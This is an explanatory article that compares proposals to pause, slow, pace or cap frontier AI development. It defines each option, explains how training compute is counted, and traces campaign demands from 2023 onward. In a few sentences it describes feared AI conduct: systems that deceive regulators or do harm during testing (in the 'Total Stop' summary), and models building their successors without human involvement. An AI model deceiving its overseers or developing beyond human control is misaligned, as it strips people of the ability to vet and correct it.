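# Pause, slowdown or compute cap: telling apart proposals to restrain frontier AI development

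## What the proposals try to restrain

Proposals to restrain frontier AI development ask companies or governments to stop, delay or limit the development of AI models more capable than today's. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. General-purpose means that one model can write prose, produce code, answer chemistry questions and operate a computer, whereas older systems each did a single job. The proposals go by names such as pause, slowdown, pacing and compute cap, which campaigners, companies and journalists use loosely. Some proposals would limit the size of a single training run, others the pace of research, and others everything that raises capability.

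### Building a frontier model

The core of such a model is a neural network, a large set of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths are the model's parameters, and a large model has tens or hundreds of billions of them. Training means running examples through the network, measuring how wrong its output is, and adjusting the parameters slightly to make the output less wrong.

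The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of AI development, beginning with pre-training. For a language model, the developer splits a very large body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and trains the network to predict each token from the ones before it. Pre-training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months and produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, the developer refines the base model by training it on selected examples and by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward can come from human judgements or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer.

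Capability also depends on what happens at run time, when somebody uses the finished model. Reasoning systems use extra computation to work through a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Developers also add software that gives models memory, a web browser and other tools, creating agents that can pursue a goal over many steps. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and run-time computation, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and bigger pre-training runs. A restriction on pre-training alone would not cover post-training or run-time computation.

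### Compute, algorithms and data

Every stage uses the same three inputs. Compute is processing power, meaning chips and the software and buildings that keep them running. Data is what the model learns from, including text that other models generate. Algorithms are the methods that turn compute and data into a working model.

Developers' reason for buying ever more compute comes from research on scaling laws. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained language models of many sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and found that prediction error fell along a smooth curve as they raised model size, data and compute together. In their fit, error varies with compute to the power of −0.05, so ten times the compute lowers the error by about 11 per cent. The gain is small for the outlay but predictable, and developers have increased training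 compute for the most compute-intensive models about fivefold a year. In the field, "scaling" means making models more capable by training them with more compute. The curve describes error in predicting text, not which abilities will appear at which model size, and researchers disagree about how far anyone can forecast the latter.

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets the same compute produce a more capable model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 but outperforms it on a range of tests. If methods become three times as efficient in a year, a training run at the end of the year can produce a model that would have needed three times as much compute at the start.

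The main difficulty with restricting only one input is that progress can continue through the others. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) argues that if governments control only compute, progress will continue through data and algorithms, and that a durable halt would have to address all three. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) favours limits on compute but also concedes that better methods would soon make any fixed limit outdated, so it proposes that a panel of experts revise the limit.

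### Counting training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of the kind computers perform on numbers with a decimal point. A rule of thumb gives the total for a language model from two facts about it:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

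Kaplan and colleagues get the 6 by counting operations per parameter per token. When a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. The backward pass, in which the computer works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as many, or 4.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, calculated as six times the parameters times the tokens. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) lists the same figure for Meta's Llama-3-70B. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) puts the training compute of the larger model in that family, which has 405 billion parameters, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, six times as much. The largest training runs have probably now passed 10^26 FLOP, about sixteen times the figure for the 70-billion-parameter model.

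Someone who knows which chips a training run used, how many, and for how long can also estimate its compute without knowing the model's design. The European Commission (2025), in the annex to its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieve in practice. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, peaks at 989 trillion operations a second. At the 50 per cent utilisation the Commission assumes in its examples, training the 70-billion-parameter model would take about 3.5 million chip-hours, or roughly fifteen days on 10,000 chips.

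The rule of thumb suits dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of theirs, so the convention is to count just the active parameters, as *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, does. Deciding which compute to count is harder than doing the arithmetic. For models that may pose systemic risk, the European Commission counts compute that contributes to the model's capabilities before deployment, including compute used to generate private synthetic data that the developer later discards. It excludes safety evaluations, failed experiments and exploratory research that contributes only to human knowledge, and it accepts an error of 30 per cent either way. Those exclusions are large. Research and development accounts for most of AI companies' spending on compute, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so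 a finished model's training compute is only part of the compute used to develop it.

The European Union's AI Act already bases some legal duties on training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a model above 10^25 FLOP is presumed to be among the most advanced. Its developer may still train it, but must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. This is a reporting threshold, an amount of compute above which duties begin.

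### Who can train at the frontier, and why governments look to chips

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, frontier runs cost roughly $500 million in compute alone, and projections for the next generation range from $1 billion to $10 billion. Few organisations can spend that much. In the United States, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do, and DeepSeek is among a small number of Chinese developers close to them. Researchers are also scarce, and Scher puts the number relevant to frontier development at plausibly thousands or tens of thousands worldwide.

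Governments could in principle restrict any of the three inputs, but people can share an algorithm in conversation or carry a dataset on a disk. According to Scher, chips and data centres are the only input with a notable physical footprint. A handful of companies, including TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SMIC, make the advanced chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that a regulator can know how much compute a planned run will use before it begins, whereas a test for dangerous abilities needs a model to test and may miss a danger that nobody thought to look for.

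Counting chips works less well on small research projects. Scher cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out around half of them using less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so a team that wants to push the frontier eventually has to run large tests, which are easier to detect.

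### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. People do this research by forming ideas, writing code, running experiments and reading the results. If an AI system takes over part of that work, better methods arrive sooner, the next system is better at the work, and the cycle shortens. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes the end point as a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. The company writes that "we are not there yet" and that the outcome is not inevitable. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes the worry that each version of Claude, Anthropic's model, could build the next without human involvement.

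Until the end of 2025, the evidence on how close this is was mixed. AI agents beat human researchers at two-hour engineering tasks but did worse at eight-hour ones. In a pilot study, AI forecasting experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that the field would soon make six years' progress in two, while skilled generalist forecasters gave 8 per cent. Fortune (2026) reported, from Anthropic's account, that by June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase, and that its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. These figures are self-reported, and the volume of code is a weak guide to the speed of research, but they come from inside a frontier developer and are consistent with the theory.

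Automated AI research changes what a restraint needs to target. In September 2025, Al Ramiah and colleagues targeted training runs above a set amount of compute. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July 2026, mentions no such amount. It calls on the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Limiting the size of runs restrains progress well as long as progress comes mainly from bigger runs. If automated research keeps improving the methods, runs within the limit could produce markedly more capable models month after month.

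How much the change of target matters depends on whether AI research is limited by a shortage of researchers or of chips, which is unsettled. If experiments need large amounts of compute, even a million AI systems doing research would have to share the available chips, and control over chips would still hold them back. If they can make progress with small experiments, such control would not. Scher notes that the extent of the compute bottleneck is not publicly established and that earlier studies disagree about it.

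### Why some people want restraint and others oppose it

People who want to restrain frontier AI development mainly want more time. *Pacing the Frontier* calls for the option to "buy time" to deal with emerging risks, build security measures and strengthen oversight, and warns of a real danger that AI capabilities will outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Anthropic wants to give alignment research (the work of making AI systems do what people intend) and society's institutions a chance to catch up. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to a wise but very slow tree to make the point that the public cannot decide about a technology that changes again before the debate is over.

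Opponents object first that a delay would postpone benefits, above all in medicine and science. They also fear that a country that holds back may lose its lead to a rival that does not. And they worry that a freeze would concentrate power, because it can entrench the companies already ahead and gives whoever enforces it control over a technology that everyone else needs. The two camps overlap. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the July statement, but he had argued in an essay that January, as Semafor reported, that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. Ilya Sutskever, head of Safe Superintelligence, also signed, and added that a bad implementation could make things worse.

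### The four options

The loose use of names starts at the source. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", in the sentence that Scientific American quotes. Fortune reported the company as "urging an industrywide pause". The "Compute Pause Button" of Al Ramiah and colleagues would block training runs above a threshold and leave smaller ones alone, which makes it a cap. "Coordinated scaling pause" has no settled usage at all, so the definition below fixes one. From here on the four terms have these meanings:

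- A *full pause* is a halt to all work that raises frontier capability, for a set time or until a condition is met.
- A *coordinated scaling pause* is an agreement among developers to stop training more powerful models together, at once or when an agreed event or measurement triggers it, while other work goes on.
- A *slowdown*, or *pacing*, is a limit on the rate at which frontier capability rises, with progress continuing.
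- An *internationally enforced compute cap* is a ban on training runs above a stated amount of compute that binds states by agreement, with verification and consequences for violation.

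## How to tell the four options apart

The names of the four options describe different aspects of a policy. "Pause" and "slowdown" are names for a result, namely what happens to frontier capability. "Cap" is the name of an instrument, a ceiling on some quantity. "Coordinated" and "international" describe a scope, meaning who takes part. One policy can therefore carry several of these names. To classify a proposal, it helps to set its title aside and put five questions to its text:

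1. What does it restrict: compute, capability, research activity or release?
2. Does it limit a level or a rate?
3. Whom does it bind: one firm, several firms, one country or many?
4. What binds them: a promise, a contract, a law or a treaty?
5. What starts it, and what ends it?

### What does it restrict?

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats the power to restrict training, post-training and inference (running a finished model) as three separate capacities that governments may need, and says they may also have to restrict research on algorithms. A ban on training would not stop anyone from running a dangerous system that has already been trained, so the authorities would have to restrict inference.

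A compute cap can limit either single training runs or a developer's total research compute. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof writes that the final training run takes only about 10 per cent of a developer's research and development compute, based on an estimate for one company in one year. The rest goes on experiments, synthetic data and other work, which a cap on single runs does not restrict. A cap on total research compute covers the experiments, but a company could still use its whole allowance on one enormous run. The blogger therefore recommends both caps.

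Outsiders can observe a release more easily than a training run, so some proposals restrict releases. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* (2026) suggests a minimum interval between a company's public releases of frontier models. Companies would delay their next release by two weeks, then lengthen the interval by two weeks after each release, up to perhaps 12 or 24 weeks. Meanwhile, they could keep training models and using unreleased ones in their own research. The public would get new models later, but the frontier might move as fast as before, so this is not a slowdown in the sense defined above. Fist and Khan, in *Should we pace AI self improvement*, write that companies already appear to use their best models internally for weeks to months before releasing them. The pause in *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 post from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts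 AI progress, also covers internal models.

Pauses that halt all capability research can still differ in how they use the freed compute. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares two such pauses in an economic model of a frontier AI company. The company normally uses half its compute for capability research, 5 per cent for safety research and the rest to serve customers. One pause moves all compute to serving customers, which ends safety research, while the other moves the freed half to safety research, raising its share to 55 per cent.

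If a proposal is meant to address concerns about automated research, restricting only training leaves most research compute unrestricted, and restricting only release leaves all of it unrestricted.

### Does it limit a level or a rate?

A restriction can limit either the level of something or how fast it grows. The two are easy to confuse because fixing the level of an input can slow the growth of the output without stopping it. Suppose capability follows effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If training compute grows fivefold a year and methods become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year without any restriction. A fixed cap on training compute would reduce that to threefold, and a cap that doubles every year would reduce it to sixfold, so both produce a slowdown. To hold effective compute constant,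 the cap would have to shrink by two-thirds every year.

The threefold figure is an assumption, and a real cap would probably also slow improvement in methods somewhat, because developers discover some methods only in large runs. But if methods improve at all, a fixed compute cap slows the growth of capabilities without setting an upper limit on them.

A limit on a rate also needs a baseline. Dean Ball, who signed the July 2026 statement by AI company employees, says the slowdown he has in mind is temporary and to a rate "still much faster than even today's" (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*). That would be an acceleration from today's rate, and counts as a slowdown only relative to a forecast of the progress that automated AI research would otherwise bring. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, similarly wants companies to slow down but expects that progress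 "will still seem fast".

A slowdown and a pause differ in their effect on danger as well as speed. Gan separates the danger of having a model of a given capability in the world, which accumulates every month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which accumulates with each gain in capability. A slowdown spreads the same gains over more months, so it increases the first danger and leaves the second unchanged. A pause removes the second danger while the pause lasts, but the first continues to accumulate. On Gan's account, extra time reduces risk only if safety research produces protection in that time.

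The typical mistakes are setting a fixed compute limit in the belief that it freezes capability, and promising slower progress without saying what it would be slower than.

### Whom does it bind?

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes the problem that an AI company can slow its own pace but not its competitors'. A company that pauses alone may lose its place at the frontier without making the world any safer. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher quoted by thezvi, disagrees, arguing that the situation is now dangerous enough for a company to stop on its own and that doing so makes it easier for others to follow.

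The same problem arises between countries. The AI Futures Project roughly estimates that American companies lead Chinese ones by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much Chinese progress comes from copying American models and methods. Restricting American companies alone could therefore gain about a year, whereas an international agreement could gain years and potentially decades. These are forecasters' judgements, but they show how much the value of the same rule can depend on who is subject to it.

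One name, such as "pacing", can also cover steps that differ in scope. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei's plan begins with outside evaluators inside each company, then moves to coordination among companies in democracies, and ends with coordination among governments worldwide. The evaluators don't limit anything by themselves, so limits on the rate of progress begin only at the second step.

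If a proposal limits "each company" without defining "company", a firm can double its allowance by splitting in two. felipecalerof adds that company-level caps hold back only the leaders, so more followers catch up.

### What binds them?

A promise is easy to make, and the company that made it can withdraw it. In August 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, quoting each company's earlier commitment to stop under certain conditions (thezvi reprints the letter). He could ask them to keep their word and threaten legislation, but the commitments gave him no way to make them comply.

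Companies that want to bind one another face antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Samuel Hammond, another commentator in the same post, suggests an industry consortium that would enforce a protocol for coordinated delays. It would have a narrow antitrust exemption modelled on section 708 of the US Defense Production Act, which lets companies cooperate under government supervision. Domestic law is simpler in this respect because the government can impose the same rule on every company in its territory without their agreement.

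A treaty is the most formal of the four options but not necessarily the strongest. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers an agreement whose parties have no technical means of halting one another's AI development. The great powers would then comply mainly to protect their reputations, which is also the main reason a company keeps a promise. A national law with inspectors and fines can be more binding than such a treaty. The definition of an internationally enforced compute cap therefore includes verification and consequences for violation, as well as an agreement.

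Drafters misread this question when they call a treaty "enforced" because states have signed it, without saying who inspects and what happens after a violation.

### What starts it, and what ends it?

A restriction can start immediately, on a set date, or when an event or measurement triggers it. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin roughly when companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median estimates for when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether to start pacing today. The employees' statement of July 2026 sets no start, because it asks for the tools to pace development later. As thezvi points out, people who want a pause want to set the pace to zero now.

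Whether a restriction is useful can depend on its timing. felipecalerof argues that preparation is most useful in a "critical window" shortly before a dangerous capability arrives, when researchers can study systems close to the ones they fear. A six-month pause that ends before this window opens doesn't lengthen it. The pause may even shorten the window, because chips and methods keep improving in the meantime and developers can exploit the accumulated improvements, known as an overhang, all at once when the pause ends.

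The end of a restraint is harder to spot than its start. A pause can expire on a set date or when somebody finds that a condition has been met. A compute cap can gradually lose its effect without being repealed, because, as Finke notes, raising the limit far enough is equivalent to ending the agreement.

Readers can interpret a pause as a permanent ban if the proposal has no stated end. A proposal with no stated start only creates an option to impose restrictions.

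### Boundary cases

*The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime that shows how the names overlap. It would prohibit training runs above a compute threshold, gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and restrict research that raises general-purpose capabilities. People could keep using existing models. The main instrument is a treaty cap, but the restriction on research would bring the result close to a full pause. Without that restriction, the same cap would produce only a slowdown.

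Even a cap below the compute developers commonly use will not pause AI, Finke points out, because data and algorithms keep improving. One reply is that a low enough cap would also limit the research that produces better algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) tested this by listing past innovations and calculating what share researchers could have developed under caps of various sizes. It concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, though caps 10 to 100 times below the compute used for frontier training in 2025 might slow it. Researchers short of compute would choose different projects, so past innovations are an imperfect guide, but that adaptation would tend to weaken the cap further.

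A compute cap set above today's largest training runs restricts nothing at first. If those runs use about 10^26 FLOP and grow fivefold a year, a cap of 10^27 FLOP starts to restrict developers after about seventeen months. It then resembles a coordinated scaling pause with a trigger, except that runs just under the limit remain legal, however capable the resulting models become.

Some slowdown rules become a pause if a government takes them to their extreme. One rule from the AI Futures Project would require companies to spend a minimum share of their compute on serving outside customers. At 100 per cent, the project writes, the rule "essentially amounts to a pause", because no compute remains for frontier training. felipecalerof more generally places pausing and slowing on a continuum of braking intensity. But some rules would not become a pause even at their extreme. The AI Futures Project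 also considers allowing AI research to use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The extreme version of that rule would ban the use of AI in AI research, but human researchers could still train stronger models. Similarly, an endless interval between releases would stop releases but not training.

A limit on risk is harder to classify because a company can choose to meet it with a pause or a slowdown. Under another of the AI Futures Project's options, outside assessors would estimate each company's contribution to existential risk, and the government would cap it at, for example, 1 per cent a month. In Gan's model, a company can meet such a cap by slowing down just enough whenever it would otherwise exceed it, or by putting all its compute into safety research first and then developing at the original full speed. In his main scenario, the least burdensome version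 of the second plan begins with seven and a half months of safety research alone, which is a full pause. The scenario is based on the AI Futures Project's judgements rather than measurements, but the classification problem does not depend on its numbers.

### Earlier attempts at sorting

In 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a written debate on pausing AI among people who already thought the technology dangerous. They could not agree on what "pause" meant. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander, sorts their positions into five:

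- A Simple Pause asks companies to stop for six months or somewhat longer.
- A Surgical Pause comes just before dangerous AI arrives and lasts as long as the leading developers' lead over their rivals allows.
- A Regulatory Pause lasts until governments have set up an agency to vet new frontier models.
- A Total Stop has no planned end, because its supporters fear AI systems that could deceive a regulator or do harm during testing.
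- No Pause leaves development alone.

Alexander's list sorts the proposals mainly by when they start and end. The participants agreed to some extent on what to restrict. Governments would ban models above a certain size, for example those trained with more compute than GPT-4, and would monitor chips to enforce the ban. The list has no category for a limit on the rate of progress, although Alexander expects strict regulators to slow progress by orders of magnitude if they do not stop it. If Finke is right about compute limits, a ban above GPT-4's training compute would also have been a slowdown. David Manheim, one of the participants, was surprised by how misleading the terms were and thought many opponents had been attacking something supporters did not propose.

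Moratoriums are also often contrasted with slowing. A moratorium in this sense is a lasting international ban on building AI that matches or exceeds humans in general ability. It needs strict enforcement, perhaps with the threat of force, and has to keep working as the technology changes. Slowing gives more time for safety research or new institutions. A single country or company can begin it with familiar measures such as safety regulation, liability rules or a compute limit, and each measure helps even without the others.

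The contrast is useful because it shows the purpose of each approach. Slowing is needed only until the preparations are ready, whereas a moratorium is itself the goal. But the two categories combine separate questions, such as how long a restraint lasts and whether it is international. A six-month worldwide halt is as international as a moratorium and as temporary as slowing, and one country could ban frontier development indefinitely by ordinary law. Someone who uses only these two categories may conclude that every pause needs a treaty.

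The AI Futures Project defines pacing as influencing when developers in a particular country, or worldwide, build AI systems that exceed a chosen level of capability. The definition usefully requires a capability level and a territory, so it answers the questions about what is restricted and for whom. But it also covers pauses and caps, because any restriction that works will delay some capability. The group's own first option for pacing is a temporary pause. Amodei uses the word more narrowly, saying that pacing does not mean halting training. Fist and Khan call the word vague. They propose that the government identify which automated research activities pose severe risks and encourage companies to move resources from those activities into safety research and wider use of existing AI. Their proposal would be a slowdown only if it made frontier capability rise more slowly.

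The AI Futures Project also classifies pacing proposals by target, incentive mechanism, authority, auditor and the auditor's access to information. Target and authority correspond closely to the questions of what a proposal restricts and what binds the parties. The scheme adds detail on auditing, which matters for compliance. It leaves out when a restriction starts and ends, which the group discusses separately, so the scheme alone cannot be used to distinguish a six-month halt from a permanent one.

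The table applies the five questions to the four options as defined earlier. "Open" means that the answer depends on the text of the proposal and can't be determined from the name alone.

| Question | Full pause | Coordinated scaling pause | Slowdown (pacing) | Internationally enforced compute cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does it restrict? | All work that raises frontier capability | Training of more powerful models; other work goes on | Growth in frontier capability, often through an input such as research compute | Training runs above a stated amount of compute |
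| Level or rate? | Level: frontier capability stays where it is | Level: no training of models more powerful than an agreed standard | Rate, against a stated baseline | Level of compute; capability can still rise |
| Whom does it bind? | Open: from one firm to all countries | Several developers | Open: from one firm to all countries | States and, through them, developers |
| What binds them? | Open: promise, contract, law or treaty | An agreement among developers, with or without legal backing | Open: promise, contract, law or treaty | A treaty with verification and consequences |
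| What starts it? | Open: a date, a decision or a trigger | The agreement itself or an agreed trigger | Open: a date, a decision or a trigger | Entry into force, though a high cap binds only when runs reach it |
| What ends it? | A set time or a condition | Open: the agreement has to say | Open: the limit can also loosen in steps | Open: expiry, withdrawal or a limit too high to matter |

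## What campaign groups have asked for since 2023

Campaign texts rarely answer all five questions. Campaign groups need people to sign or to attend demonstrations, and every added detail gives somebody a reason not to. One text may therefore call for a pause in its title, support a limit on growth in a later paragraph and propose a ban in its list of measures.

### Six months above GPT-4

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which did much to make "pause" a common word in the debate. By early May it had 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The signatories asked all AI labs for an immediate pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the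 time.

By the definitions above, "Pause Giant AI Experiments" called for a coordinated scaling pause. It said this did not mean a pause on AI development in general, and that researchers should keep making existing systems safer, more robust and more accurate. The distinction between improving existing systems and building more capable ones has become less clear as post-training has grown, because the same work can make an existing model both more accurate and more capable.

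The letter does not define "more powerful". A lab could take the phrase to mean more parameters, more training compute or better test results. A lab with better methods could beat GPT-4's test results with a smaller model.

The signatories asked labs to pause voluntarily, in a way that was public and verifiable and included all key actors. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. The signatories set a minimum length for the voluntary pause but not for the moratorium, and they did not name the governments that would have to act.

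The letter was also unclear about whether the pause would end after six months or once safety protocols were ready. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared protocols, and outside experts would audit them, so that any system that followed them was safe beyond a reasonable doubt. If the protocols had not been ready after six months, a lab that resumed training and a lab that kept waiting could both have claimed to follow the letter.

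One passage in the pause letter also supports a slowdown. It quotes an earlier OpenAI statement that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast the compute used for new models grows, and the signatories reply that this point has come. Such a limit would still let each new model use more compute than the last, while the pause would have stopped any model more powerful than GPT-4.

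### An indefinite halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to keep very capable AI under control, did not sign the letter. Business Insider reported that he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. His colleague Nate Soares did sign, so even people with largely the same view of the risk disagreed about whether a six-month pause was worth supporting.

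In the TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He argued that the field had taken more than sixty years to reach its 2023 capabilities, and that making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long. On that estimate, six months is about a sixtieth of the time required.

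Yudkowsky's main measure is a ceiling on the compute used to train any AI system. The ceiling would fall as training methods became more efficient, which addresses the objection that a fixed cap only slows capability down. But a falling ceiling would be hard to sustain for decades. If methods became three times as efficient every year, the ceiling would have to drop to 1/243 of its original level after five years. After thirty years, a ceiling that began at 10^25 FLOP would be about 5 × 10^10 FLOP, which a single H100 chip can perform in a fraction of a second. Efficiency is unlikely to triple every year for three decades, especially without large experiments. Even so, the calculation suggests that a halt as long as Yudkowsky had in mind would eventually have to restrict research on methods too, but the measures he lists act on chips and training runs.

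Some of those measures go beyond a cap. Yudkowsky wanted governments to shut down all large clusters of AI chips, which developers also use for experiments, post-training and serving customers. He considered one exemption, for systems that solve problems in biology and are not trained on internet text, but would have dropped it if it complicated the agreement at all.

He also wanted the ban to reach countries that had never agreed to it, which is important for classifying the proposal. Governments would track every chip sold and be willing to bomb a cluster built by a country outside the agreement. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, which carried extracts from Yudkowsky's article, disagreed about whether this still counted as enforcing a treaty. One objected that a treaty binds only the states that sign it. Another answered that a country that stayed outside the Biological Weapons Convention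 and openly flouted it could also expect retaliation, possibly by force.

### Thresholds that fall over time

Another open letter of 2023 called on governments to negotiate an international AI treaty. The treaty's first component would be "global compute thresholds", internationally upheld limits on the compute used to train any one model, with a procedure for lowering them as algorithms improve. The signatories also proposed a commission to monitor compliance, access to models whose capabilities stay within estimated safe limits, and a joint safety laboratory modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics.

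One early reader asked whether "threshold" meant a maximum that nobody could exceed. Another reader thought so, and the rest of the sentence supports that reading. The question was reasonable because the threshold in the European Union's AI Act only triggers a reporting requirement. "Cap" or "maximum" would be clearer in a proposal for a ban.

The treaty's effect depends on the procedure for lowering the thresholds. The treaty would hold capability roughly level if the thresholds fell as fast as methods improved, but would only slow its growth if they fell more slowly. The signatories wanted to prevent an "unchecked escalation" of capabilities, which is consistent with either outcome.

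### PauseAI's proposal and its versions

PauseAI, a movement that organises volunteers and protests, started in 2023 and has described what it wants to pause in several ways. According to its own announcements, it demonstrated at Google DeepMind and Microsoft in May 2023 to demand a summit to pause AI development, urged the UN Security Council in July to pause the largest training runs worldwide, and called in August for a pause on "dangerous AI development". Governments could meet the July demand by stopping the runs of a few companies. The August wording could also cover experiments and post-training, depending on what counts as dangerous.

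The movement's written proposal is more exact. In the version of 9 October 2024, PauseAI (2024) asks for a pause on training AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4" until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. It supplies the measure that was missing from the 2023 letter. A general AI model counts as more powerful than GPT-4 if it meets any one of these conditions:

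- it has more than 10^12 parameters;
- its training takes more than 10^25 FLOP;
- its developer expects it to exceed GPT-4's capabilities.

The capability condition makes this pause more than a compute cap. A developer that found a much more efficient method could stay below 10^25 FLOP and still fall under the pause. But the condition also makes the rule depend on uncertain forecasts of what a model will be able to do.

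In the version of 4 February 2025, PauseAI (2025) asks instead for a "temporary pause" on training "the most powerful general AI systems". Taken alone, the new phrase greatly changes the scope. "More powerful than GPT-4" sets a fixed threshold that more models cross each year, whereas "the most powerful" covers only the leading models at any given time, so a model can drop out of the category when a stronger one appears.

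The definition under the heading hardly changed, however. PauseAI kept both numbers but replaced the comparison to GPT-4 with an expected score above 86 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. GPT-4 had scored about 86 per cent. The new condition is easier to check but narrower, because a model could get much better at programming or acting as an agent without scoring much higher on the test. The threshold is therefore still fixed, although the heading suggests that it moves. Today's largest training runs probably exceed the compute limit more than tenfold, so the pause would now also cover models well behind the frontier. Anyone who cites the proposal has to decide whether to follow the heading or the definition.

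The word "temporary" is new too, but the condition for ending the pause is the same in both versions. Developers may train a general AI system above the threshold only if its safety can be guaranteed. PauseAI adds that the alignment problem may be unsolvable, and that in this case nobody should ever train such systems, so the pause is temporary only if researchers solve the problem. It would also end model by model, as an international agency approved individual training runs, and might never end for everyone at once.

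This agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would also have to approve new training runs above a much lower size. PauseAI gives the example of one billion parameters, a thousandth of the parameter limit in the definition. Between the two sizes, the proposal is a licensing system under which developers with permission could continue training.

PauseAI also revised the route to the treaty. In 2024 it wanted a summit to produce a treaty that all members of the United Nations would sign. By February 2025 three summits had passed without a binding result, and PauseAI called for a faster process that no single country could veto. It also called the involvement of both the United States and China crucial. If an agreement would be pointless without them, either could still block it by staying away, even without a formal veto. In both versions, PauseAI called on individual countries,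 above all the United States, to pause on their own in the meantime.

PauseAI's site index still uses the 2025 wording, but the movement also uses broader language. Its strategy page, *Theory of Change*, summarises the same proposal as a demand to "globally halt frontier AI development". Development includes research on algorithms and post-training as well as training runs, so the summary describes a full pause, which is broader than the proposal's restriction on training. Da Rui and Fournes use both kinds of wording in their essay *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. They describe the movement's public demand as a pause on "advanced general-purpose AI development", and the treaty they hope for as a global moratorium on training the most capable systems.

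Their 2026 essay also explains why the wording stays loose. Da Rui and Fournes describe the pause as a means of preventing catastrophe, which the movement would give up if a better one appeared. They argue that a movement needs one clear demand and cannot rally behind a hedged set of policies. They see PauseAI's work as building public pressure, and mostly leave drafting policy to organisations such as MIRI and ControlAI. This division of labour is sensible, but it makes a campaign slogan poor evidence of what its supporters would accept in a treaty. Da Rui and Fournes also note that PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leadership and approach, so its statements are not PauseAI's.

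### From limits on compute to bans on superintelligence

Several groups have since moved from seeking restrictions on training runs to seeking a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI whose capabilities exceed those of humans. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing it until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. The institute had asked for a six-month pause in 2023, but the new statement set no fixed period.

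ControlAI, a campaign group that briefs politicians, made a similar move. Its head, Andrea Miotti, co-wrote *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which mainly proposes a ban on developing AI systems above an agreed amount of compute. The group later called for a ban on superintelligence. StopAI, a protest group, wants a permanent ban, with no condition for lifting it. MIRI writes that survival depends on delaying superintelligence as soon as possible and "for as long as necessary", wording that doesn't specify how to impose the delay or how long it should last.

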